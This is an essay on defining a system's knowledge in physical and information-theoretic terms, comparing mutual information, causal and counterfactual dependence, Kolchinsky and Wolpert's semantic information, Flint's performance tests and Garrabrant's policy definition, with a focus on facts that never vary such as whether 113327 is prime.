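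This gives the right result for the sailor, who knows roughly why barometers work. It is less useful for a physical definition, because reconstructing a causal chain requires beliefs about causes. If we drop the requirement to reconstruct the chain, the definition is nearly the same as mutual information, since a stable correlation between two things almost always means that one causes the other or that something else causes both. For example, the computer's casing would count as knowing about the marks that the same light had left on a nearby wall. In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, Goldman (1976) still explains knowledge by the causal processes that produce or sustain a belief, but no longer requires a causal link between the belief and the fact.

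Under the strict definition, the sailor wouldn't know about the coming storm any more than the barometer would, because the sailor's expectation doesn't depend causally on the storm either. It therefore doesn't help to say that the barometer registers only the pressure and that whoever can infer the storm is the one who knows about it. The strict definition would also suit Flint's purposes poorly, since a robot vacuum cleaner that has learned when its owners come home would know about their past arrivals but not about tonight's.

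### Backup mechanisms

*Is Knowledge Safe?* (Baumann, 2008) quotes a passage in which Nozick himself recognised a different problem. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well when he visits. If he were ill or dead, the family would tell her he was well to spare her feelings. She would believe he was well whether or not it was true, so she fails the first tracking condition. But it would be absurd to say she doesn't know he is well when he is standing in front of her.

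Nozick answers by holding fixed the method by which the grandmother forms her belief. If her grandson were ill and she looked at him, she would not conclude from looking that he was well. Barrington replies that this depends on how we describe the method. If it is "looking at him", we can suppose that an ill grandson would have been sitting quietly with a book, and that she would have thought him healthy and fond of reading. If it is "watching him run around", an ill grandson might have run sluggishly, and she might have thought he was getting fat. If it is "watching him zip around", the only cases of illness left to consider are those in which he still zips around. She would be fooled in all of them, because a description that fixes all of her evidence leaves her no way to detect a change in the fact.

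With a machine, we can at least trace the mechanism. Suppose the object in the container is at position 3, the computer finds it with its camera and records a 3 in memory, and a saboteur stands ready to overwrite the memory with a 3 if the object is anywhere else. The saboteur does not act on this run, but the memory would have read 3 wherever the object was, so it does not depend on the object's position. If the saboteur is present on every run, the memory always reads 3, so it has zero entropy and shares no information with the position. Yet the camera worked properly, and a robot arm that used the record would find the object. We can recover the intuitive answer, that the computer knows the object's position, by keeping the saboteur inactive while we move the object, because the memory then changes. Lewis's own solution was to look for a chain of dependence, which exists here because the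 memory depends on the image and the image depends on the object.

But Barrington's objection also applies to the machine if the saboteur is replaced by someone who would put a convincing decoy at position 3 if the real object were elsewhere. With the decoy there, the camera would produce the false record by the same mechanism that now produces the true one, and there is no separate backup to switch off. A chain of dependence survives if the decoy would look very slightly different from the real object, but it seems strange for knowledge to depend on that difference. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* (2017) moves the requirement from the belief to the reasons for it. The grandmother's reason is the sight of a healthy boy, which she would not have had if he had been in bed. This seems right for people, but a physical definition would then need an account of what counts as a machine's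 reasons.

Other philosophers have reversed Nozick's first condition and require that a belief be safe, meaning that it is true in nearby situations where the person holds it. Baumann offers a counterexample with two bank robbers who always wear masks of each other's faces. One day a mask slips and a passer-by sees the robber's real face. The passer-by knows who it is, but he could easily have formed the same belief, falsely, about the other robber in his usual mask. A defender of safety might reply that such situations are not near enough to count. Baumann tries several definitions of nearness, including sameness of evidence and sameness of method, and finds that they either count the situation with the masked robber as near or exclude it only because the belief would be false there.

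Barrington also argues that dependence leaves out justification. In Barrington's example, a patient chooses an extremely accurate medical test that a mass of evidence has discredited, but only through extraordinary coincidences. Her belief in the result tracks the truth, but Barrington denies that it is knowledge, because she had strong reason to distrust the test. This is a fair objection to Nozick's analysis of the word "knowledge", but it matters less to someone who wants to predict a machine's behaviour, since a machine that relied on the test would act correctly despite the published evidence against it.

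### Traces with no effect

The casing is a more serious problem. If someone moves the object, the pattern of photon damage on the casing changes, as do the camera's images and the contents of the computer's memory, so all three depend causally on where the object is.

The counterfactual form of the definition attributes even more knowledge to the casing than mutual information did. Random noise on the casing might hide the object's position from every observer, but particular marks would still have been different if the object had been elsewhere. The same is true of the message that encrypts the object's three-digit position with a random key. If the position had been 100 instead of 101 and the key the same, the message would have been 111 instead of 110. Every change in the position changes the message, so the message depends completely on the position, although the two share 0 bits and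 nobody without the key could learn anything from the message. The interventionist form gives the opposite result, since all eight messages remain equally likely wherever we put the object.

We could amend the definition to require that the state affect something further along, but this will exclude the casing only if we can say which effects matter. The object's position affects the memory, which affects where the robot arm goes. Marks on the casing also have effects, since they slightly alter how the metal reflects light, and so how warm the opposite wall becomes.

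### Information that a system needs to survive

*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) defines semantic information as the information a physical system needs about its environment to keep existing. The definition applies to any physical system, living or not.

Some birds store food in a forest and remember where they put it. To test whether this information is valuable to them, one starts with a joint distribution p(x,y) over the states of the birds and the forests, in which each bird's memory matches its own forest, and chooses a timescale, here a year. One then places the birds in forests at random, which replaces p(x,y) with p(x)p(y). The birds and forests are the same as before, but the mutual information between them is now zero. Finally, one works out what would happen over the year in both cases, under the same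 physical laws, and compares how well the birds do. Birds that can't find their food are more likely to die, so the information was valuable to them.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure how well a system does by its viability, which they define as minus the entropy of its state at the end of the period. They use entropy because a living thing can occupy only a tiny fraction of the states its atoms could form. According to an estimate they cite, the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2^46,000,000. A bacterium whose state has high entropy is therefore very unlikely to be alive. The value of the information is the system's viability in the original case minus its viability in the scrambled case.

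A rock's information about its surroundings does almost nothing to keep it intact. Rocks swapped between fields crumble no faster over the following year. A hurricane depends on a flow of energy from warm sea to cold air, but if it were moved to another stretch of warm sea, it would be in much the same condition an hour later. The computer's casing is like the rock, because the marks on it do nothing to hold it together.

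Complete scrambling shows that some of the information matters but not which part. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system with 1 bit about which of two places contains food and 1,000 further bits that do nothing for its survival. To separate them, they scramble the information partially. A function φ sorts the environment's states into groups, and the system's state then depends only on the group:

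p̂(x|y) = p(x|φ(y)).

φ changes nothing if it puts every state in its own group, and it destroys all the information if it puts them all in one group. Among the groupings that leave viability unchanged, Kolchinsky and Wolpert choose the one that preserves the least mutual information. The information it preserves is the semantic information, which in this example is the 1 bit about the food.

They also simulated an agent that starts in the middle of five locations in a row and knows exactly which one contains food. It begins with log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits of information about the food's location. The agent can eat whenever it is within one location of the food, so it does equally well at the start whether the food is at location 2, 3 or 4. Treating these three locations as a single group doesn't reduce its viability. The resulting groups have probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and their entropy,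 about 1.37 bits, is the semantic information. Scrambling all the information would reduce the agent's viability after five steps by about 22.1 bits, because an agent that goes without food for too long enters a high-entropy state that represents death.

This test improves on dependence because it identifies information that the system uses, without requiring us to know how the system encodes it. It also assigns content to the system's states. The content of a state is the probability distribution over the environment, given that state, once everything irrelevant has been scrambled. For example, when the agent's target is location 2, the content of that state is that the food is equally likely to be at 2, 3 or 4.

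The content still can't be systematically false. Suppose an agent always stored the location one step past its true one, but needed the exact location to survive. The content of its states would still be the true location. However, the value of its information could reveal the mistake. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a bacterium that senses the direction of food and swims away from it. Its information has negative value because the bacterium would do better with its senses scrambled.

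Scrambling only a system's initial information about its environment would miss most of the information that matters to a bacterium, which senses as it swims. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore also apply the test to information that a system acquires over time. They measure this with the transfer entropy, I(Y_t; X_{t+1} | X_t), which is the information that the environment's present state, Y_t, gives about the system's next state, X_{t+1}, beyond what the system's present state, X_t, already gives. They scramble this flow at every step and count only the part that affects viability. This distinguishes observation from the correlations that build up whenever two objects touch.

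Redundant information also complicates this test. If an agent knows about two food sources and can reach only one in the time available, scrambling its information about either source may do it no harm as long as the other information remains. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that there are then two equally good ways to remove the unnecessary information, each keeping the information about a different source. The test shows that the agent has redundant information, but not which of the two facts it knows.

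A deeper difficulty is that a system can know many things that have no bearing on its survival. The computer in the container lasts just as long whether its record is accurate or scrambled, so it has no semantic information about the object, even if a robot arm always uses the record to find the object. Treating the computer and arm as one system doesn't help, because they would also survive a failed search. The simulated agent stores the food's exact location, yet on this measure it has no semantic information about whether the food is at location 2 or 3. The result also depends on the timescale, since a bird's memory of its caches may not affect its survival over a minute. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that the researcher chooses the viability function, but they defend it as less arbitrary than an ordinary goal because it applies to any physical system and because almost any goal requires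 the system to go on existing. That is true, but it makes survival a precondition for using knowledge rather than a measure of how much the system knows.

Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, drops survival altogether. His example is the Buddha, whose teachings changed the world but probably did not change how long he lived. Bartlett scrambles some of the information in a system, lets the system develop, and measures how much the distribution of its final states differs from the distribution without scrambling. His measure of this difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits when two distributions are the same and 1 bit when they have no states in common. He then divides the divergence by the number of bits scrambled.

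The computer's record now counts, because it changes where the arm goes. Unfortunately, the casing also counts. Suppose its marks are permanent, and we replace them with those it would have had if the object had been elsewhere. The casing still has the wrong marks at the end of the period, so no final state of the altered system is a possible final state of the original. The divergence is therefore 1 bit, the largest possible value. We could exclude the casing by comparing only certain parts of the world or by ignoring microscopic differences. Bartlett lets the researcher choose what to scramble and over what period, and it seems the researcher must also choose which consequences to count.

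### Swapping the turn

Flint looks for the downstream difference in performance. He starts with a computer that is trying to send a message to a satellite but has only enough power to transmit once. At first, it has about the same chance of eventually finding the satellite wherever the satellite is. As it collects radio signals and settles on an estimate, it comes to depend on that estimate being right. Just before it transmits, it would fail if the satellite were anywhere other than the estimated location. Flint finds this counterintuitive, since we usually think of knowledge as making us more flexible. But someone who learns to use a search engine also becomes worse off in all possible worlds where search engines give false answers.

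He turns this into a test with a go-kart whose computer uses a camera to judge the shape of each turn and plan for it. As the kart enters a right turn, we freeze the world, replace the turn with a left one, and let the kart continue. It takes the left turn badly, because it has already partly committed itself to going right. We then compare this with how well it takes the same left turn after approaching it normally. In general, one moves an agent from its environment e to various similar environments e′ and calculates the average of

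R(e′) − R(e→e′),

where R(e′) is its performance if it was in e′ from the start and R(e→e′) is its performance after the switch. The greater the average loss, the more the agent knew about e. Suppose that the kart normally takes 5 seconds over the left turn, but 8 after the switch. Its loss is 3 seconds.

A simpler kart drives straight ahead until it hits a wall, corrects its course slightly and carries on. If it takes 12 seconds over the left turn, it will also take 12 seconds after the switch, because it was not preparing for either turn. Its loss and its knowledge of the turn are therefore both zero. Adding sensors and a hard drive that records everything does not change this result, because the kart never uses the recordings. The recorder has more mutual information with the track than the planning kart's computer does, which made it a counterexample to Flint's previous definition.

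The go-kart test resembles the scrambling of the birds and forests, since both break the match between a system and its surroundings and then check whether the system does worse. Flint's version applies to a single kart on a single occasion, and it can measure knowledge unrelated to survival. This switch would not show knowledge in a kart that had wrongly expected a left turn, because the kart would take the left turn about as well as usual.

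But the test needs a standard of performance, so we again have to define a goal physically. It also works only if the system is slow to adjust. A kart with a camera and processor fast enough to replan instantly would lose no performance, although it knew the shape of each turn while taking it. Flint claims only that the test works on a kart whose model takes time to build up. And some losses have little to do with knowledge of the surroundings in any ordinary sense. A plant grown in deep shade may do badly when moved into full sun, while a plant of the same kind that grew in the sun thrives there. Under the test, the shaded plant would count as having knowledge of the shade. Flint, who treats genomes as stores of knowledge, might accept this, but many people would call it adaptation.

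### The ship that sinks

Flint gave up on the go-kart test because of the ship whose crew maps a coastline and then goes down with the map. If we replaced the coast with a different one just after the crew finished the map, the ship would sink in the same way, and we would measure no loss of performance. Yet anyone who had boarded the ship would have found an accurate map.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure can do better here, because it applies to a distribution over many cases. If only one surveying ship in a hundred sinks, the maps still have value across the fleet. But this approach gives up the advantage of judging a single run, and someone must decide that the doomed ship belongs with the others. If every ship in the ensemble sinks before using its map, the value is zero again.

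A more natural reply is that the map counts because somebody could have read it, which is how Charlie Steiner explained the intuition. Another of Flint's commenters suggested modelling this capacity with a medieval smith. The smith chooses in advance what to do with every kind of iron, but he must treat two kinds alike if he can't tell them apart. A label that varies with the iron's composition removes this constraint, giving him a wider choice of plans, whether or not he ever uses them. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, has a definition that also depends on the policies available to an agent. In the ship's case, the map made it possible for the crew to adopt plans that depended on the shape of the coast.

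Another commenter tried to define usable knowledge in causal terms. A map contains knowledge of the coast for a helmsman to the extent that he can make his steering depend on the coast by looking only at the map. He is actually using the knowledge if changing the map would change his steering, and if the map lets him reach his destination from a wider range of starting conditions. Seeing the coast itself should also add little once he has the map, but a lot if he doesn't. For a map that nobody is using, the test is whether a small change, such as carrying it onto the helmsman's ship, would lead him to use it. The commenter saw that this test fails for a helmsman on the other side of the world, who has no reason to consult the map. He would use it only if his goals changed, which is not a small change.

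The reply also raises the question of the data recorder again. If possible use is enough for the map, it should be enough for the recordings. As one reader pointed out, we could retrieve the go-kart's hard drive just as we could board the ship, and we would find accurate recordings on it. The same reader noted that using the recordings takes more computation. A map shows the shape of the coast directly, whereas someone with the recordings must first work out the shape of the track from the sensor data.

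The definition with the helmsman can treat usable knowledge as a matter of degree. Suppose he has 10,000 hours of video taken from passing ships instead of a map. He can't steer by the coastline until he has watched enough to work out where it is, and watching all the video would take him about fourteen months without a break. A fast computer might extract the coastline before the ship reached the first headland, so the amount of usable knowledge in the videos depends on who or what uses them.

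## Why both definitions fail for facts that never vary

A computer that has run Christiano's prime checker, C, on the number 113327 seems to know that the number is prime, and a rock seems not to. Neither definition can distinguish the computer from the rock, because whether 113327 is prime is a constant fact, meaning that it has the same answer in every situation in the ensemble.

As with a two-headed coin, only one answer is possible, so the entropy of F is 0. Learning S cannot, on average, increase the uncertainty about F, so H(F|S) is also 0, and

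I(S;F) = H(F) − H(F|S) = 0

for every system S. The computer, the rock and a number theorist who has proved the result all share 0 bits with the fact. Making the computer less reliable doesn't change this. If it misprints its answer on one run in a hundred, the printout has some entropy, but F still has none.

Under the mutual information definition, a system S knows something about a fact F if I(S;F) is above zero, and knows F completely if I(S;F) equals H(F). When F varies, H(F) is above zero, so complete knowledge implies some knowledge. When F is constant, as with whether 113327 is prime, I(S;F) and H(F) are both zero for every system. The definition then contradicts itself, because it implies that every system knows F completely and that no system knows anything about F.

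Dretske, in *Epistemology and Information*, reaches the second result with an unreliable informant called Bubba, who assures someone that 3 is the cube root of 27. A necessary truth generates no information, so Bubba's word carries all the information anyone needs to know it, and mathematical knowledge becomes very easy to get. Dretske's stricter 1981 definition gives the first result, because it requires the fact's probability to be below 1 before the signal arrives. The Informational Turn's *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske’s Knowledge and the Flow of Information* suggests requiring instead that the receiver can't derive the fact from the information it already has. This better describes the computer before it runs C. A physical definition would then have to state what a machine can derive, and presumably how long it may take.

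### Interventions and impossible suppositions

The interventionist form of the causal definition requires two answers to compare, and F has only one. An experimenter can make C output 0 by typing in 113328, which is even, but this changes the question C is answering. If she edits C's code, she changes C and not the fact. No intervention can make 113327 composite, so no system depends causally on the fact that it is prime.

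The tests based on use also fail for facts that never vary. If the environment has only one possible state, Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling changes nothing, so the information has no value to any system. Flint's go-kart test would require moving the computer to a world where 113327 is composite and checking whether it performs worse there, but no such world exists.

The counterfactual definition gives the opposite result. On the standard account of counterfactuals, "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in the closest possible worlds where A holds. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the sentence is true whatever B is. So it is true that C would have output 0 if 113327 had been composite, and also true that C would have output 1. It is also true that the rock would have been different, so by this definition the rock's state depends on the fact as much as C's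 output does.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads Nozick's first tracking condition, which philosophers call sensitivity, as requiring that the person not believe p in the close possible worlds where p is false. When p is a theorem, there are no such worlds, so everyone who believes p meets the condition, including a student who chose the answer by tossing a coin. Some philosophers reject the standard account of impossible suppositions and look for a reading on which only one of the two sentences about C is true. Replacing sensitivity with safety does not help when p is a single theorem, because the theorem is true in every situation where anyone believes it.

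### Truth in every compatible situation

In epistemic logic, which studies reasoning about knowledge, an agent knows that something is so if it is so in every situation compatible with the agent's information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who has acute hearing but can't see the yard outside. The yard has a hen that is always clucking, and it may also have a dog that never barks. What Zoe hears is compatible with a hen alone or with a hen and a dog, so she knows that there is a hen but not whether there is a dog.

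We can turn this into a physical definition by replacing the agent's information with the system's state. A system in state s knows the answer to F if the answer is the same in every situation of the ensemble where S = s. This works well for the camera in the shipping container, since the object is at position 3 in every situation where the computer has recorded a 3. But 113327 is prime in every situation compatible with the computer's state or the rock's, and the same holds for every other mathematical truth, so by this definition the computer and the rock both know all of them.

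Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience. The problem also includes the implication that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. Jaakko Hintikka, who introduced this approach in 1962, saw that this implication conflicts with how people use the word "know", because someone may know p and fail to see that q follows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can read his early logic as describing what is implicit in an agent's knowledge. He later allowed for "impossible possible worlds", which contain contradictions that the agent has failed to notice. Another approach, awareness logic, defines explicit knowledge as implicit knowledge of something the agent is also aware of.

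These proposals describe the difference between the computer and the rock but don't explain what it consists of. The computer has ruled out the impossible worlds where 113327 is composite, and the rock has not. To apply this to a physical system, we would need to know which impossible worlds its state rules out, which is about as hard as answering the original question.

Robert Stalnaker proposed an account of belief that comes close to combining correlation with use. Soysal's *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience* states it as two requirements. An agent believes P if it is in a state that would carry the information that P under normal conditions, and if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy its desires in a world where P and its other beliefs are true. If P is a theorem, the agent would be in any given state only if P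 were true, and the worlds where P and its other beliefs are true are the same as the worlds where its other beliefs are true. Any agent with some beliefs therefore believes every theorem. The requirement about action does not help, because the theorem makes no difference to which actions would succeed.

Stalnaker replies that mathematical ignorance is about sentences. On his view, someone who seems not to know that 5,801 is prime actually doesn't know that the sentence "5,801 is prime" expresses a necessary truth. Whether it does is contingent, since the words might have meant something else. So we could build an ensemble in which this varies by including situations where people use "prime" to mean "even".

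Such an ensemble fails because it varies the meaning of "prime" while the arithmetic stays the same. C divides 113327 by smaller numbers in the same way whatever people mean by "prime", so its output would be independent of whether the sentence is true. If programmers who used "prime" to mean "even" would have written a different program under that name, the output does vary with the truth of the sentence, but it does so because the programmers know their language.

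Soysal is more concerned with a problem about consequences. Suppose Ola knows that certain axioms express necessary truths, and that anything derivable from them by certain rules does too. It follows from this that every theorem expresses a necessary truth. If Ola knows everything that follows from what she knows, she again knows every theorem. Stalnaker answers that a mind can be divided into fragments, so that knowledge available for one task may be unavailable for another. For example, a person may be able to say whether "dreamt" is an English word ending in "mt" but be unable to think of it for a crossword. Soysal replies that Ola can have the axioms and rules in mind together, for a single task, and still not see what follows from them. Soysal instead makes mathematical knowledge depend on the agent's computational abilities, so that it no longer extends automatically to everything that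 follows.

### Knowledge as a choice of policies

Scott Garrabrant's *Knowledge is Freedom* (2018) defines knowledge by what an agent is able to do. Let E be the set of possible environments and A the set of actions. A policy is a function p from E to A, which assigns an action to each environment, and P is the set of policies that the agent could carry out. A fact is a function φ from E to a set F of answers. To form a conditional policy, choose a policy c(f) from P for each answer f, and in each environment follow the policy chosen for the answer there:

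p_c(e) = c(φ(e))(e).

The agent knows the fact if P also contains every policy formed this way, that is, if P is closed under conditionals on the fact.

Suppose an agent can push a red button or a green one. If it knows whether the sky is blue, and could always push red or always push green, then it could also push red when the sky is blue and green when it isn't. An agent whose only options are to always push red or always push green therefore does not know whether the sky is blue.

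This definition gives every agent knowledge of every constant fact. If φ(e) = f₀ for all e in E, then for any choice of c

p_c(e) = c(f₀)(e) for every e,

so p_c is the same policy as c(f₀). That policy was in P to begin with, which means that P is closed whatever it contains. A program that branches on whether 113327 is prime only ever runs one branch, and any agent that can carry out that branch alone can carry out the whole program.

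An agent with a single available policy counts as knowing everything, including facts that vary. Every c(f) must be that one policy, so every conditional policy reduces to it. Garrabrant finds it weird that an agent with only one action vacuously knows all things. A rock is presumably such an agent, if it is an agent at all.

A commenter suggested also requiring that the agent be able to demonstrate its knowledge. For any two different answers, some available policy must act differently in some environment with the first answer than in some environment with the second. This excludes the agent with only one action. For constant facts, though, the result depends on which answers the list includes. If the list for 113327 is {prime}, there are no two answers to compare, so every agent still meets the requirement. If the list is {prime, composite}, no environment has the second answer, so no agent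 can meet the requirement.

Garrabrant also shows that an agent with a real choice can't know its own action. Suppose the agent is part of its environment, so its action is one of the facts about E, and it could always do a or always do b. If it knew its action, it could follow the policy of doing b in environments where it does a, and a in all others. No consistent environment contains an agent that does this, so the policy is not in P. Mutual information gives the reverse result, that a system has perfect information about itself from the start. Garrabrant's result also fits how people deliberate, since someone who is still deciding doesn't yet know what she will do.

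Under this definition, an agent can lose knowledge by giving up options and regain it by giving up more. The agent that has all four policies for the two buttons knows whether the sky is blue. If it rules out the policy of pushing red when the sky is blue and green otherwise, the remaining three policies are not closed, so it no longer knows the colour of the sky. If it then gives up two more policies, leaving only one, it knows everything.

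The definitions give these results for the primality of 113327:

| Condition for knowing F | Who meets it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| I(S;F) is above 0 | No system | There is no uncertainty about F to reduce |
| I(S;F) equals H(F) | Every system | Both are 0 |
| S raises the probability of the answer to 1 from something lower | No system | The probability is already 1 |
| Setting F to another answer changes the probabilities of S's states | No system | F has no other answer |
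| S would have been different had the answer been different | Every system | The supposition is impossible, so the conditional is true automatically |
| The answer is the same in every situation compatible with S | Every system | The answer is the same in every situation |
| The available policies are closed under conditionals on F | Every agent | Only one branch is ever used |

### Constancy that comes from the ensemble

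A fact can also be constant because of how somebody chose the ensemble. If the experimenter puts the object at position 3 of the shipping container on every run, its position has zero entropy, so a computer that finds it with a camera has no mutual information with it. In a deterministic world with only one possible starting state, everything that happens is constant in this way. The mutual information definition then implies that nobody in that world knows anything, while epistemic logic implies that every rock knows everything.

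Both definitions can still work here, provided the object can be in more than one position. If the experimenter varies its position, the mutual information returns to 3 bits. As with facts that rarely vary, the causal definition doesn't need a new ensemble, because an intervention can put the object at position 5.

Any measurement of information holds some facts constant. Dretske observes that a voltmeter's reading carries information about a voltage only if we take for granted that the spring inside has not weakened and that no prankster has interfered. He calls these fixed facts "channel conditions". In *Epistemology and Information* he treats an instrument's fresh batteries the same way.

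But people know facts of this sort too. A technician who has just tested the batteries surely knows that they are good, yet the definitions don't count this as knowledge in an ensemble where the batteries are always good. If the batteries are instead dead on one run in a hundred, their condition has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, and a perfect tester's reading carries all of that information. The batteries and the tester work as before, and only the ensemble has changed.

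Physical laws are an intermediate case. No experimenter can alter the strength of gravity, but a physicist can write down a consistent model in which it is different, so there are other situations to include, though they may not be very informative. In Conway's Game of Life, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. Imagine a huge pattern that works as a computer and has this rule written in its memory. To measure what the pattern knows about the rule, we could start it from the same configuration under the normal rule half the time and under an altered rule the other half. Under the altered rule, the computer would probably break down within a few steps and leave a pattern different from a working computer, so the pattern would carry a full bit of information about which rule applies. Almost any other pattern would too, whether or not it had the rule written in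 it.

Widening the ensemble can't help with mathematical facts. However many starting states, laws or universes we add, 113327 is prime in all of them, so F has no entropy unless we include impossible situations.

### Factors that a stored number already determines

The following example suggests that this trouble extends beyond pure mathematics to theories of knowledge about the physical world. Someone picks two different primes from 11, 13, 17 and 19, with every pair equally likely, and writes their product, N, on a slip of paper. N is then 143, 187, 209, 221, 247 or 323. A computer reads the slip and stores N. Later it runs a program that finds the two factors.

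The fact F is the answer to "Which two primes did she pick?" It varies from run to run and has an entropy of log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. Since no two pairs have the same product, N leaves no uncertainty about the primes, and

I(N;F) = H(F) − H(F|N) = 2.58 − 0 = 2.58 bits.

The computer therefore has all the information about the factors as soon as it stores N. Factoring N adds no information, even though that seems to be when the computer finds out what the factors are.

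The other definitions give the same answer. The choice of primes causes the number on the slip, which causes the contents of the memory, so the memory depends causally on the factors before the computer has factored anything. If the memory holds 187, the primes are 11 and 17 in every compatible situation, so the computer also knows them under epistemic logic. F varies over the whole ensemble but is constant among the situations where the memory holds 187, so the problem of constant facts returns within that smaller set.

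The data-processing inequality, which already told against the camera that records everything, explains why no calculation can help. Let R be what a machine has stored and M the result of some calculation. The theorem applies if M depends on F only through R, so that once one knows R, learning M says nothing more about F. In symbols, I(F;M|R) = 0. There are two ways to split up the information that R and M together carry about F:

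I(F;R) + I(F;M|R) = I(F;M) + I(F;R|M).

The second term on the left is zero, and the second term on the right can't be negative. It follows that

I(F;M) ≤ I(F;R).

The result also holds for calculations that use random numbers, provided these are independent of F.

Mutual information can even fall when a machine finds an answer. Suppose the computer needs only the smaller prime and deletes N after finding it. The smaller prime is 11 for three of the six products, 13 for two and 17 for one, so its entropy is about 1.46 bits. The computer's information about the pair has dropped from 2.58 bits to 1.46, and its information about the smaller prime is still 1.46 bits, as it was before the computer did any work.

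The difference between having N and having its factors hardly matters for numbers this small, but the security of much internet traffic has depended on it for large ones. RSA encryption publishes the product of two very large primes and relies on outsiders being unable to find those primes. Both definitions imply that anyone who has downloaded the product knows the primes.

Chloe Thompson's measure, which compares the lengths of the shortest programs that produce an answer with and without the record, doesn't separate the two cases either. A program that factors any number by trying one divisor after another is a few lines long, so the shortest program that gets the primes from N is short too. The factoring program may take longer than the age of the universe to finish, but the measure depends only on program length.

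Dretske has a better answer than most, because he requires the information to cause a belief. He describes someone who glances around a room with 28 people in it. Her visual experience contains the information that there are 28, but she hasn't counted, so she neither believes nor knows it. The computer that has only stored N is in a similar position. On Dretske's account, recognition requires picking out one piece of information and discarding the rest, so he would count deleting N as progress, even though it reduces the mutual information.

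This gets the order of events right, but the result still depends on the ensemble. Of the six products, only 187 contains the digit 8. A numerologist might be convinced that any number containing an 8 is 11 × 17. When she reads 187, the 8 causes her to believe that the primes are 11 and 17, and given the 8, the probability that they are is 1. By Dretske's definition, she knows the factors. If we add the prime 23 to the list, none of the new products contains an 8, so she still knows them. If we also add 2, the product 2 × 19 = 38 contains an 8, so the probability falls below 1 and she no longer knows them.

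Garrabrant's definition might also distinguish storing a number from factoring it. Suppose a robot has stored N and must open the door marked with the smaller prime before it has time to factor anything. It doesn't seem that the robot could carry out the policy of opening the right door whatever N is, so it doesn't know the smaller prime. But the policy is a list of six numbers with a door beside each, which would easily fit in the robot's memory, and the robot could carry it out if it happened to have the right list. Whether it knows the factors therefore depends on what "could" means, and Garrabrant says he is confused about this. In a reply to a comment, he suggested that an agent could do whatever some underlying proof process has not ruled out, and that the environments should represent the agent's own beliefs. An agent that had not yet tested whether 113327 is prime might then have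 environments in which the number is composite. The proof of universal knowledge would no longer apply to that agent, but we would have to identify its beliefs and its proof process before we could say what it knows.

### Theories that set mathematics aside

Philosophers who proposed these definitions mostly knew about the problem. Dretske lists three responses to the case of Bubba: let the probabilities reflect how far the hearer trusts Bubba, judge Bubba by everything he might say on all subjects, or limit the theory to contingent facts. Dretske chose the third. Goldman did much the same in 1967, applying his causal theory only to empirical propositions because he thought the traditional analysis of knowledge was adequate for other truths.

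The traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief probably isn't adequate for facts that never vary. Suppose a careful student multiplies 384,384 by 20,201 on paper and makes two slips that cancel out. She has good reason to trust her work, but her answer is correct only by luck. Cases like this led Goldman to abandon the traditional analysis for empirical knowledge. The analysis is also hard to use in a physical definition, because it relies on justification, which nobody has defined for an object like a shipping container.

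Limiting the theory to contingent facts also does not resolve the factoring example. Which primes someone picked is a contingent fact that generates 2.58 bits, so the restricted theory still has to explain when a computer that has stored N comes to know the primes.

*Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* describes Nozick's analysis as designed to accommodate knowledge of necessary truths. Everyone passes his first tracking condition for a theorem, so only the second can rule anyone out. It requires that the person would believe p in nearby situations where p is true. This excludes the student who tossed a coin, since it could easily have landed the other way and she would then have believed that 113327 was composite. It doesn't exclude a toy that prints "prime" whatever number one types in. If we treat the printout as a belief, the toy believes that 113327 is prime in every nearby situation,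 and it is right in all of them. It would also print "prime" for 113328, but both conditions apply only to its belief about 113327.

*Mathematical Truth* (1973), by Paul Benacerraf, raises a deeper difficulty for causal theories. Benacerraf compares "There are at least three large cities older than New York" with "There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17." The sentences seem to have the same form, so if the first is about cities, the second should be about numbers. But on the usual view, numbers have no location and don't cause anything. If knowing about something requires a causal connection with it, nobody knows anything about numbers. To avoid this conclusion, one can give up the causal requirement and find another account of how people know mathematics, or deny that mathematics describes such objects and find another account of what makes it true.

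Hartry Field, in *Realism, Mathematics and Modality* (1989), restates the problem without assuming any theory of knowledge. Most of the mathematical sentences that mathematicians accept are true. If a stranger's beliefs about daily events in a remote village were nearly always correct, we would expect some explanation, and we would be suspicious if none were possible. Field thinks that someone who believes in mathematical objects similarly owes an explanation of mathematicians' reliability.

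Field's challenge seems less severe for C than for set theory. C gets the right answer because its code tries possible divisors, and 113327 objects can't be arranged in equal rows of any length except 1 and 113327. There is no comparable procedure for checking an axiom about infinite sets. But Field wants an explanation of reliability across many different sentences, each with a fixed truth value. Neither definition measures that correlation, because mutual information and causal dependence are both defined for a single fact across different situations.

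## Testing a system on many questions instead of one fact

Field judges mathematicians' reliability across many sentences, and we can apply the same idea to both definitions. Whether 113327 is prime never varies, but the answer to "Is n prime?" depends on n, so we can vary the question while keeping the mathematics fixed. Each situation in the ensemble is a run in which somebody gives the system a number n. F is the answer to "Is n prime?", and S is the system's reply.

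Suppose that n is equally likely to be any odd number from 3 to 999. There are 499 of these, of which 167 are prime and 332 are composite, so

H(F) = −(167/499) log₂(167/499) − (332/499) log₂(332/499) ≈ 0.92 bits.

Testing many questions also makes the causal definition work again. An experimenter can change the correct answer by typing in a different number and see whether the reply changes. This changes the question, but under the repaired definition a system knows a whole class of questions, and it knows a single fact because that fact falls within the class.

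### Six programs

The following programs each reply "prime" or "composite":

| Program | Correct replies out of 499 | I(S;F) in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Trial division | 499 | 0.92 |
| Trial division with every reply reversed | 0 | 0.92 |
| Base-2 Fermat test | 496 | 0.88 |
| "Composite" if n ends in 5, otherwise "prime" | 265 | 0.12 |
| Always "composite" | 332 | 0 |
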